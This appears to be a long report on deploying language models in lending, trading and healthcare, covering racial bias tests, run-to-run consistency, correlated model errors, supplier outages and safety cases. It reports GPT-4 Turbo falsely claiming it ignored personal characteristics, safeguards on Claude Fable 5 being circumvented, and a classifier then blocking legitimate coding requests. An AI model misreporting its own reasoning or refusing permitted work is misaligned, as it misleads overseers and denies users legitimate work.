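The researchers repeated the GPT-4 Turbo test with one sentence added before each question: "You should use no bias in making this decision". The approval gap disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell by about 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Telling the model to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

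The added sentence also lowered the model's recommended rates for white applicants by about 0.11 points. A lender that added it to make decisions fairer would have cut its income from everyone, perhaps without noticing. Any change to the instructions therefore calls for a new test of the whole system, including the rates it recommends.

Leaving race out also helped. The team's draft conference slides, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2026), compare the model's rates with those of real lenders on 1,000 approved loans. The figures below adjust for differences in credit score, debt and loan size relative to property value.

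| Who set the rate | Extra interest for Black borrowers |
|---|---|
| Real lenders | 0.03 points (not significant) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race not stated | 0.06 points (not significant) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race stated | 0.43 points |

Bowen and colleagues argue that charging Black borrowers more was probably not even profitable, because those borrowers fell behind on payments about as often as white borrowers. The evidence for this is weak. The difference reported in the slides is 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher, which is wide given that fewer than 10% of all borrowers fell behind.

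The model's rates helped predict which borrowers would fall behind, and they predicted this better than the real lenders' rates. But once the researchers took the credit score into account, the model's rates added no detectable predictive value. A lender therefore has little reason to pay for an LLM's assessment of applications that consist only of numbers.

### Tests on newer models

The eight models are now more than two years old, so these gaps may not reflect how current models behave. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) ran a similar mortgage test on other models, with the applicants' race stated, and again found differences in the recommended rates.

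The more recent test by Tripathy and Buckmann found no significant gap in approvals. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or white name, and gave them to Google's Gemma 3. The model approved 27.1% of applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with white names. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 points in favour of Black names to 0.7 points in favour of white names, which excludes the 1.3-point gap that GPT-4 Turbo showed. Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 also treated the two groups alike.

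Even so, the name changed Gemma's decision in 22 of the 1,500 pairs. The model approved only the white applicant in 12 of them and only the Black applicant in 10. These differences nearly cancelled out in the average, but in each of the 22 pairs an applicant was still rejected because of their name.

The researchers also found that the models still represented race internally, although it barely affected their decisions. A model could therefore pass this test and behave differently under other instructions. The three models were fairly small and free to download, the applications were invented, and the study mainly tested loan approval, not price. Neither newer study repeats the original experiment on the leading commercial models of 2026, so it is still unknown how those models would treat stated race.

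Research on hiring suggests that lenders would be unwise to guess how a model is racially biased. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of job applications. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 points. An OpenAI model from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. A lender that corrected for the first model's bias and then applied the same correction to the second could have made the second less fair.

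The result of a bias test also depends on how the test signals race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, which found that different signals of the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the answers. A lender that tests only names could miss a bias that depends on addresses or on how applicants write, so it should test the details its own model receives.

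### Running the same task fifty times

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's answers to the same request vary. They ran five kinds of finance and accounting tasks 50 times each between December 2024 and February 2025, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and collected more than 3.4 million outputs. They set the temperature to zero but used a different random seed for each run.

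The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini.

| Task | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a sentence in a company report is about the future | Same answer in all 50 runs for 96% of sentences |
| Judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral | Two runs agreed on more than 97% of texts |
| Sort Federal Reserve statements into five categories | Same answer in all 50 runs for 56% of statements |
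| Predict a company's earnings | Amounts differed by about 6% between runs |
| Summarise a company report | Very similar meaning, but lengths differed by about 8.5% |

The models' answers were very consistent for simple choices and varied more when there were more options. Across repeated runs, each of the three models almost always gave the same answer on whether a company's earnings would rise or fall, even when the predicted amounts varied.

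Newer models weren't always more consistent. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more consistent than GPT-4o mini at sorting Federal Reserve statements, but its earnings forecasts differed by 10% between runs, compared with 2% for GPT-4o.

Changing the model could alter results more than rerunning the same one. Each model was highly consistent across runs, but GPT-4o mini identified 24% of sentences as being about the future, while GPT-3.5 Turbo identified 18%. A bank that tests only for variation between runs would miss such a shift when its supplier replaces the model.

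### Whether combining runs helps

Combining several runs helped considerably. Averaging five runs reduced the variation in text length from about 8.5% to 3%. For classification, taking the most common answer from three to five runs achieved most of the improvement. With newer models, this also made judgements of tone more accurate.

A vote helps most where the model is already fairly stable. If each run independently gives the model's usual answer with probability p, the chance that a majority of three runs gives that answer is:

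**p³ + 3p²(1 − p)**

The first term covers three usual answers and the second covers exactly two. The table also shows the result for five runs.

| One run gives the usual answer | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a model approves a borderline loan application in six runs out of ten, a majority vote of five runs still has a 32% chance of refusing it. Such an application should probably go to a person. The lender can identify these cases easily by running the model three times and, if the runs don't all agree, passing the file to a loan officer instead of counting votes.

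This method finds only unstable answers. If a model gives every applicant with irregular income the same unfair refusal, all three runs will agree.

### Small models and exact wording

Khatchadourian and Franco used a much stricter standard, counting two outputs as the same only if every character matched. They ran five models on three tasks, 16 times per task at each of two temperatures, for 480 runs. The tasks were answering questions about three large banks' annual reports, writing a structured summary for a client, and turning a question into a database query. The table shows the share of identical outputs at temperature zero.

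| Model | Questions on annual reports | Client summary | Database query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Raising the temperature slightly, to 0.2, reduced matches on annual reports for every model except GPT-OSS, which stayed at 12.5%. Database queries remained identical for the other four models. As in the 50-run study, tasks with a narrow set of acceptable outputs were the most stable.

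The evidence does not fully support the paper's conclusion that banks should use small models for regulated work such as credit decisions. The five models differ in more than size, and only one is very large. Both researchers work for IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models with a perfect score. With 16 runs per task, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 81%.

Matching text is a poor way to check whether a model's lending decisions are consistent. A model that writes "income is too low" in one run and "income is insufficient" in the next fails a text-matching test, even though it gives the applicant the same answer. The researchers acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness.

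### Agents that analyse financial data

More recent tests cover agents that carry out a whole analysis. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (November 2026), agents judged whether returns in simulated market data were predictable. Each agent analysed the same data three times. Some datasets contained no pattern, and in others the pattern explained 1% of the variation in returns.

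| Model | Same conclusion in all three runs, no pattern | Same conclusion in all three runs, weak pattern | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 80% | 85% | 12% |
| Sol | 85% | 70% | 15% |
| Terra | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% | 47% |

The last figure for Qwen3-32B follows from the other two. When three yes-or-no answers don't all match, two of the three possible pairs differ. Qwen's answers didn't all match for an average of 70% of datasets, so about 47% of pairs differed (two thirds of 70%), compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

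There were only 20 datasets of each kind, so the ranking of the three leading models could easily change in a larger test. A pattern this weak is also hard for anyone to detect. But a conventional statistical test would at least give the same result each time on the same data. An investor who asked one of these agents only once would have no sign that it might have reached a different conclusion on another run.

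Results varied much less in *QuantEval* (January 2026), a benchmark that tests models on financial questions, quantitative reasoning and writing code for trading strategies. Across three runs of three commercial models, scores for questions and reasoning varied by less than half a percentage point, and the share of trading programs that ran varied by less than 2.6 points. That share differed by more than 50 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the benchmark is a sound way to rank models that far apart.

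A language model's overall results can stay stable while its individual decisions change. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) illustrates this with research papers instead of loans. GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 records twice and kept 493 the first time and 509 the second, but it changed its decision on 94 records (8.3%). If these had been loan applications, the lender's approval rate would have looked steady, but 94 applicants' results would have depended on which run the lender used.

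### Reasons owed to a refused applicant

A loan decision that can't be repeated costs money, because staff have to check it again, and creates a legal problem. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons, even when the lender's software is hard to explain. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't merely say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score.

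A conventional scorecard makes such reasons easy to find. Here is an invented one with a pass mark of 120 points.

| Factor | Points received | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 55 | 80 | 25 |
| Debt compared with income | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Loan compared with property value | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Total | 105 | 200 | 95 |

The applicant lost the most points for having too much debt compared with their income, so the lender can give that as the main reason for the rejection. The applicant can also act on it, and would have passed with 15 more points for that factor.

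An LLM can write a clear reason for a loan decision, but it generates that reason as a second piece of text and may have based the decision on something else. Before their experiment, Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate when assessing loans. It replied that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals", but the 6,000 test applications showed that they did. The researchers also point out that the training data of leading models included the text of US fair-lending law, yet this did not make the models follow it.

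That reply was a general assurance, not an explanation of a particular refusal, but it shows why a lender can't treat a model's account of itself as evidence. The lender has to test the stated reason by changing the fact it refers to. If the stated reason for a refusal is that the applicant's debts were too high, the lender can lower the debts in a copy of the application and run it again. If the model still refuses, the debts were not the deciding reason, or not the only one. The lender needs to run both versions several times, or it may mistake random variation for an effect.

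A model's explanations may also vary more than the facts they rest on. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times. Its answers to "what" questions, such as which data the researchers had used, were more consistent than those to "why" questions. If lending is similar, an applicant who asked twice could get the same refusal with two different reasons.

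A safer design is to have the LLM read the documents and a fixed formula make the decision. The formula then provides the reasons, and the same extracted facts always give the same result. Tripathy and Buckmann warn that bias in what the LLM extracts can still carry over into the decision. Simple mistakes can too. Suppose an applicant earns $8,400 a month and pays $2,400 towards debts, which is 29% of their income. If the LLM misreads the income as $4,800, the share rises to 50% and the formula rejects the application. The refusal letter will then give the applicant a false reason, even though it accurately describes the formula's calculation.

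The applicant is then the person most likely to notice the mistake, if the letter is specific. An applicant who is told "Your debts are 50% of your income of $4,800" is more likely to correct an error than one who is told "your debts are too high." A lender could catch many of these errors earlier by showing applicants the extracted figures before it decides.

The lender also needs to keep a record of the original output, the instructions and the exact model version. If a regulator asks about a refusal a year later, running the application again may give a different answer, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. Without this record, the lender can't show what happened in an individual case. Rules on validating bank models and the EU AI Act add further requirements.

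### How loan officers compare

Defenders of LLMs can reply that human loan officers are biased and inconsistent too. Evidence supports both claims, though much of it concerns lenders' decisions as a whole rather than individual loan officers' decisions, and the size of the bias is disputed. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) found that differences in credit score, income, down payment and similar factors explained about half of the racial gaps in US mortgage refusals in 2018 and 2019.

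Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, explain most of the gap using confidential data that included recommendations from automated underwriting systems, which assess an applicant's risk without using race. Only 1 to 2 percentage points remained unexplained, and risks missing from their data accounted for at least part of that.

The 8.5-point gap in GPT-4 Turbo's approvals is much larger than those figures, but it isn't fairly comparable because the prompt stated the applicant's race and asked for a decision from a short list of facts. The 1.3-point gap for names is a better comparison, and it is about the same size as the unexplained human gap. The newer models that showed no gap for names may even do better than people. The methods still differ, since the experiments with LLMs held everything but the name constant, while studies of real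 lenders have to adjust for every other difference between applicants.

Lenders that want an alternative to loan officers already have automated underwriting systems that don't use race. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even at the same bank and with the same loan officer, although their loans cost almost the same. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost. A lender could therefore use it to reduce some of loan officers' bias without taking on an LLM, whose answers vary.

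Human inconsistency is also well documented, though not specifically for loan officers. Wang and Wang used more than 4,000 sentences that experts had labelled positive, negative or neutral, with all the experts agreeing on fewer than half. GPT-4o mini's repeated runs agreed with each other more than the experts did on 52.5% of the sentences, and less on only 4.8%.

This comparison favors the model because it compares one model's repeated answers with answers from several people. A fairer test would have one expert label the same sentences twice, or compare several models with several experts. When experts split evenly over a sentence, a model's consistent label may obscure real doubt about which label is right.

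A lender can use its own files to compare the model's consistency with that of its loan officers. It could have two officers independently decide the same 400 past applications, have each decide them again a few months later, and run the model on them twice. If the model changed its answer on 8% of the files, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 11%. An officer who changed 15% of decisions would be clearly less consistent than the model, but a difference of two or three points could be due to chance.

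## When many firms depend on the same few models

Two loan officers at different banks tend to make different mistakes, so a creditworthy borrower whom one wrongly refuses has a fair chance with the other. If both banks use the same model, the second bank will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

When firms depend on the same few models, one fault can affect many of them. Models can make the same mistakes, so errors at different firms fall on the same people or happen at the same time. A supplier can also have an outage or withdraw a model, which stops work at all its customers at once.

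### How often models give the same wrong answer

Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

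| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The last column differs because Helm's questions have three wrong options each, while most of HuggingFace's have nine.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. So a firm that buys the two best models, hoping they will fail on different cases, may be disappointed. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

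Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern among accurate models, since every good model would appear to make the same mistake. The study covers models released by early 2025 and uses mostly multiple-choice questions, so the percentages may not apply to writing a care plan or a loan memo.

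### One model checking another

Shared mistakes weaken any system in which one model checks another. Suppose two models are each wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If the second model is wrong in half of the cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of cases, which is ten times as many.

If the second model answers each case separately and a person looks at every disagreement, an error gets through only when both models give the same wrong answer:

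**uncaught errors = first model's error rate × share of those cases the second also gets wrong × chance that the wrong answers match**

The table applies this to 100,000 cases. It uses the two Helm figures for the last term, 33% for independent models and 60% for related ones.

| | Independent errors | Related errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 250 | 2,500 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 83 | 1,500 |
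| Disagreements that a person must settle | 9,667 | 6,000 |

The related models let through 18 times as many errors but disagree less often, so a manager who took agreement as a sign of quality would choose the worse pair. Still, checking with a related model is better than not checking, because the first model alone would let through 5,000 errors. The assumption that the second model errs half the time is invented, and a firm would have to measure that share on its own cases.

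Organisations also use models to grade other models' test answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge scores less accurate models too highly, especially those from the same company. Suppose a judge answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the model it grades answers 800 correctly. Both are right on 780 and both are wrong on 80, and they give the same wrong answer on 48 of those 80. The judge accepts answers that match its own, so it marks 780 + 48 = 828 as correct, although only 800 are. To correct for this, people need to grade a sample of the same answers.

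### Applicants whom every firm rejects

The same study simulated how job applicants fare when firms screen them with related models. Twenty models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. The table shows how many applicants get no interview when 20 firms fill the same kind of job.

| How the firms rank applicants | Applicants with no interview |
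|---|---|
| At random, independently | 0.3% |
| Each with a randomly chosen model | About 20% |
| All with the same model | 75% |

The first figure is 0.75²⁰, the chance that an applicant misses the top quarter 20 times in a row. The last follows from the setup, because firms that share one ranking all interview the same quarter of applicants. Some applicants in the middle row may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% were not necessarily all treated unfairly.

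Sharing a model also benefited successful applicants. When each firm had one vacancy, they got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. Lending is unlikely to have this offsetting benefit, because a bank has no fixed number of loans to make. When every bank wrongly refuses a sound borrower, nobody else necessarily gains.

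Firms did best with the latest models, which were the most accurate individually, even though the models' mistakes were more alike. Each lender therefore has a reason to choose the same leading models as its competitors rather than accept a worse one for the sake of variety.

### Whether language models follow the crowd

In financial markets, similar decisions can do harm even when each is reasonable. If many investors sell the same asset at once, they push its price down further, which can force others to sell. Investors may sell together because of herding, which means ignoring their own information to follow other traders.

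In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested whether language models herd. They repeated an experiment first run with 32 financial professionals, this time using two Claude models from Anthropic and one model each from Meta and Amazon as the traders. Each trader sees what others have done, receives a private signal about an asset's value that is right 70% of the time, and then decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

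In the first version, the asset is worth either 0 or 100. In the second, there is only a 15% chance that its value has changed from 50, so the market price adjusts slowly and following the crowd can be profitable. The table uses figures from the June 2026 conference slides for Hansen and Lee (2026), *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*.

| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
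| First version: bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one | 46% | 61% |
| First version: traded the same way whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Second version: bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one | 51% | 97% |
| Second version: traded the same way whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

When the models did ignore their own signal, they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that markets with more AI advice could have fewer price bubbles.

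But the models herded less partly because they did not use all the useful information they had. In one case, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would have bought after the first and sold after the second. It did not take into account the earlier trades, each of which was evidence of another trader's signal.

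A good signal multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. Three more purchases than sales therefore raise the odds from even to about 13 to 1. A bad private signal would reduce them to about 5.4 to 1, which still makes the asset worth about 84. (The slides give 83, after allowing for the occasional uninformed trader.) At a price of 62, buying was therefore the best decision regardless of the trader's private signal.

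In the second version, when the researchers added guidance on maximising profit, the agents followed the crowd in 47% of decisions. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units. A trading firm would have an obvious reason to give its agents similar guidance, so the low rate of herding might not last in practice.

The models were also influenced by colour, a quirk that traders across a whole market could share if they used the same models. The models almost always traded correctly when green meant good news and red meant bad. With the colours reversed, they made the correct pair of decisions only 51% of the time, and in 25% of cases they bought on bad news and sold on good.

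### What central banks worry about

Hansen and Lee's experiment doesn't settle what happens when many firms use the same model, a risk they explicitly left out of their study. Traders who never look at one another can still act alike if they all get their information from one source. If ten traders have independent signals that are each wrong 30% of the time, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten instead rely on one model's reading of the news, which is also wrong 30% of the time, the chance is 30%.

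In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warns that many firms using the same models or data could take similar positions, then sell together in a crisis. It also warns that a hidden flaw in a widely used model could lead many lenders to misjudge the same risk, and compares this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when many firms mispriced risk together. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, also lists market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers among the weaknesses that AI could create.

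These are scenarios, and AI could also make markets steadier. The Bank notes that better analysis might help firms avoid positions that would force them to sell in a crisis. Using a variety of models could also help. In the simulated markets of *Machine Spirits* (2026), language models behaved very differently from one another, so a market where firms use many models may be less uniform than one where they all use the same model.

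The largest gap in the evidence is how agents behave in a crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has tested whether agents herd more when markets are under stress. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is running simulations and working with other countries to understand how agents might affect trading.

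### How much downtime a supplier's promise allows

Availability is the share of time that a service works, regardless of whether its answers are right. A supplier that promises 99.5% availability can be down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

| Availability | Downtime in a year |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88 hours |
| 99.5% | 44 hours |
| 99.9% | 9 hours |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes |

The timing of downtime matters as much as the total. Most offices would hardly notice 44 hours spread evenly at about seven minutes a day, but a single 44-hour outage would leave them almost two days without loan decisions or drug checks.

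A service that needs several suppliers is less available than any of them. If a bank's loan system needs a model with 99.5% availability and two other services with 99.9% each, and their outages are independent, the system works 99.3% of the time. It is down for about 61 hours a year.

A second supplier can greatly reduce the risk, but only if the two don't fail together. If two models each have 99.5% availability and fail independently, both are down for about 13 minutes a year. If half of the first model's outages also affect the second, perhaps because both run in the same data centre, both are down for about 22 hours a year.

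The Bank of England cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that caused IT outages worldwide in July 2024 and interrupted some banking and payment services. The fault was not in a language model, but it shows how one supplier's mistake can disrupt many firms at once. The Bank warns that if customer services come to rely on a few AI models, an outage could leave many firms unable to make urgent payments.

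### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A model can also become unavailable while it is working normally. Anthropic launched its flagship model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, 2026, and suspended it three days later. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government then ordered Anthropic to block access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

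The model returned on July 1 after being unavailable for 19 days, or 456 hours, more than ten times the downtime that 99.5% availability allows in a year. A customer with a contract for 99.5% might have received a refund, depending on its terms, but would still have been without the model for those 19 days.

Buying the same model through a second company would not have helped either. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry all offered Fable 5, and all three had to restore access afterwards. To protect itself against this kind of withdrawal, a firm needs a model from a different developer. Even that might have failed if the government's concern had extended to other developers' models. Anthropic maintained that several competing models could find the same software vulnerabilities.

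The suspension probably disrupted hospitals and banks very little, because few organisations could have built anything important on a model that was three days old. The same order would have done far more damage if it had applied to a model that clinics had used for a year.

Access changed again within days of the model's return. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions on July 8 and charge for each use instead. After complaints, the company postponed the change until July 12. A small firm that relied on a subscription would have had little time to find the money or another model.

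### Updates that make earlier tests out of date

Fable 5 also behaved differently when it came back. Anthropic had added a classifier, a separate program that screens requests, without changing the core model. If a request looks like an attempt to get around the safeguards, the classifier sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A customer who had tested Fable 5 in June could therefore get answers from a different model in July.

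Anthropic warned that the classifier might stop some legitimate coding requests. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, which tests models, saw Fable 5's debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9 after the model's return. BridgeMind blamed the classifier for sending too many tasks to the older model. Nobody has independently verified the scores, but a firm could check for a similar drop by repeating its own tests.

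Suppliers change models for many other reasons, such as lower costs or new features. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium said that firms have limited control over these changes and often get short notice. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a while. But the programs around the model can still change, and the supplier eventually retires the fixed version.

When a provider retires a model, customers have to switch to another, and much of their evidence about the old model doesn't apply to the new one. Utah's record of clean renewals would be weak evidence about a new model, and a lender's approval rate could change overnight. If hundreds of lenders receive the same update on the same day, they could all start making the same new mistake.

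A firm can detect large changes in a model by running a fixed set of cases with known answers through it every day. Suppose the model usually gets 10 of 500 cases wrong. If an update raises its error rate from 2% to 5%, it will get about 25 wrong, which is hard to miss. If the rate rises to 2.5%, it will get 12 or 13 wrong, which could easily be chance. Comparing individual answers with earlier ones makes the test more sensitive, though some answers will vary even when the model hasn't changed.

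According to the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), some large international banks read release notes for features they haven't approved, periodically reassess the models they buy, and require suppliers to notify them of changes. Release notes and notifications cover only what the supplier discloses, so a bank also needs its own daily test of the models.

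### Rules for critical suppliers

Bank regulators can't normally inspect a bank's software supplier the way they inspect the bank. The UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created an exception by letting HM Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if the supplier's failure could threaten financial stability. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee that supplier together.

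Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents (Verdict, *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*, 2026). They must also keep regulators and customers informed during an incident (Bank of England, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties*, 2026). Banks remain responsible for choosing their suppliers and planning for failures.

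The first four designations of critical third parties, in July 2026, covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. None of the nine was designated for developing AI models. Google and Microsoft also supply models, but the regulators oversee only specific services that the financial system depends on, so the designations don't necessarily cover those models.

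Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. The government would have good reason to do so once the failure of one model would force many banks to stop important work. However, designation would not have prevented the Fable 5 suspension, because a UK regulator can't overrule a US export order.

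The EU has a similar system under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The act requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, report serious incidents and plan how to leave suppliers that support critical work. EU authorities can also designate critical technology suppliers and oversee them directly. They had designated 19 by July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. DORA affects model developers that haven't been designated mainly through the terms financial firms must include in their contracts with them.

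Neither system covers hospitals or logistics firms. Other laws require some of them to plan for disruptions to their services. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, for example, applies to many hospitals and transport companies. But a hospital usually has to negotiate with its model supplier alone, with much less bargaining power than a large bank.

### Whether the fallback would work

In a non-binding consultation draft, the Financial Stability Board suggests that firms have a plan for switching to another supplier or doing the work manually for important uses of AI. Such plans are unreliable until firms have tested them, and only a minority of UK firms in the 2026 survey had tested a plan for leaving a cloud supplier.

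To switch models quickly, a firm has to adapt its instructions to the second model and measure that model's error rate in advance. The second supplier also needs enough capacity, because other customers will be switching at the same time. If a supplier with half the market fails and all its customers move to one with a quarter, the second supplier has to handle three times its usual traffic.

A firm could instead run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, where no supplier can switch it off remotely. This protects its access to the model, but many firms may download the same one and so make the same mistakes.

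Some work can continue without a backup model. If Penda's AI Consult fails, the clinical officer can still treat the patient, although without the tool's check for mistakes. A warehouse can calculate its orders with the standard formula. But a patient whose automated renewal service is down needs a doctor or pharmacist with time to help, who may be hard to find in the places where the service is most useful.

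Doing the work by hand often fails because too few people remain to do it. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan files a day, and ten employees handle 100 each with a model's help. Without the model, each can handle only 25, so 750 files go unfinished every day. Once the model is back, the team can process up to 1,100 files a day, which reduces the backlog by only 100 a day.

| Length of outage | Unfinished files | Working days to catch up |
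|---|---|---|
| 1 working day | 750 | 7.5 |
| 5 working days | 3,750 | 37.5 |
| 13 working days | 9,750 | 97.5 |

The period in the last row is about as long as the Fable 5 suspension, which covered 13 working days. The bank would need more than four months to recover, even if its employees had lost none of their skill.

The bank can find out how well its staff would cope by switching the model off for a day and recording how many files they finish and how many errors they make. It could then decide in advance which files staff should handle first when the model is unavailable. Ten people who finish 250 files a day can keep up with the urgent ones if those make up no more than a quarter of the total. If the share is higher, the bank needs more trained staff or a second model it has already tested.

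## What has to be shown before deployment

A tested fallback limits the damage when a model stops working, but an organisation also needs good grounds for deploying the model. Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and a safety case is the document that sets out both. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil rigs have written safety cases for decades, and England's National Health Service (NHS) expects them for software.

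### Clinical safety cases in England

The standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and a second standard, DCB0160, applies to the hospital, surgery or care provider that uses it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer under DCB0129. The main documents are a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report.

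A hazard log lists the ways a system could harm a patient. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to keep a log that tracks each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with dates or version numbers. Here is an invented entry for an AI note-taking tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the record.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The draft omits a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned |
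| Possible harm | Another clinician later prescribes penicillin |
| Causes | Background noise, or a summary that is too short |
| Controls | The doctor reads and signs the draft; the tool lists allergies separately |
| Evidence | Tests on recorded consultations; a recheck of signed notes |
| Remaining risk | A rating of likelihood and severity with the controls in place |

The safety case report uses the log to set out claims, arguments and evidence. A claim should be specific enough to be proved wrong, for example that fewer than one in 500 allergies mentioned by patients are missing from the signed note. Suppose tests show that the tool omits one in 50. That evidence supports the claim only when combined with an argument that doctors restore more than nine in ten of the missing allergies before signing. If they restore only half, one in 100 will be missing from the signed note.

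The manufacturer can measure how often the tool omits an allergy, but not how carefully doctors in a particular surgery read the drafts at the end of a long day. The surgery needs its own evidence, so it makes sense to have two standards.

The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England acknowledges that they don't adequately address newer technologies, including AI and the "ambient voice" technology behind note-taking tools. It held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025. Participants wanted the requirements to stay mandatory but said the gaps included AI governance and monitoring after launch. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England plans to publish a response before it changes them.

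The standards are also less binding than they sound. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is legally required, but health and care bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions. Parliament has since strengthened the duty in the underlying law to "must comply" and extended it to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions to be issued under those powers.

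### A safety case for approving freight invoices

The same method works outside medicine. Suppose a retailer receives 100,000 invoices a year from the carriers that deliver its goods. Employees compare each one with the agreed rate and the delivery record, at a cost of $4 per invoice. An audit finds that they still approve 200 wrong invoices a year, at an average loss of $400 each, or $80,000 in total. The retailer wants a language model to approve routine invoices and pass the others to employees.

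Its safety case first defines the model's scope. The model may approve domestic invoices of up to $5,000 from carriers with a current contract, but may not change bank details. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. The payment system should enforce these limits because a model can fail to follow its instructions.

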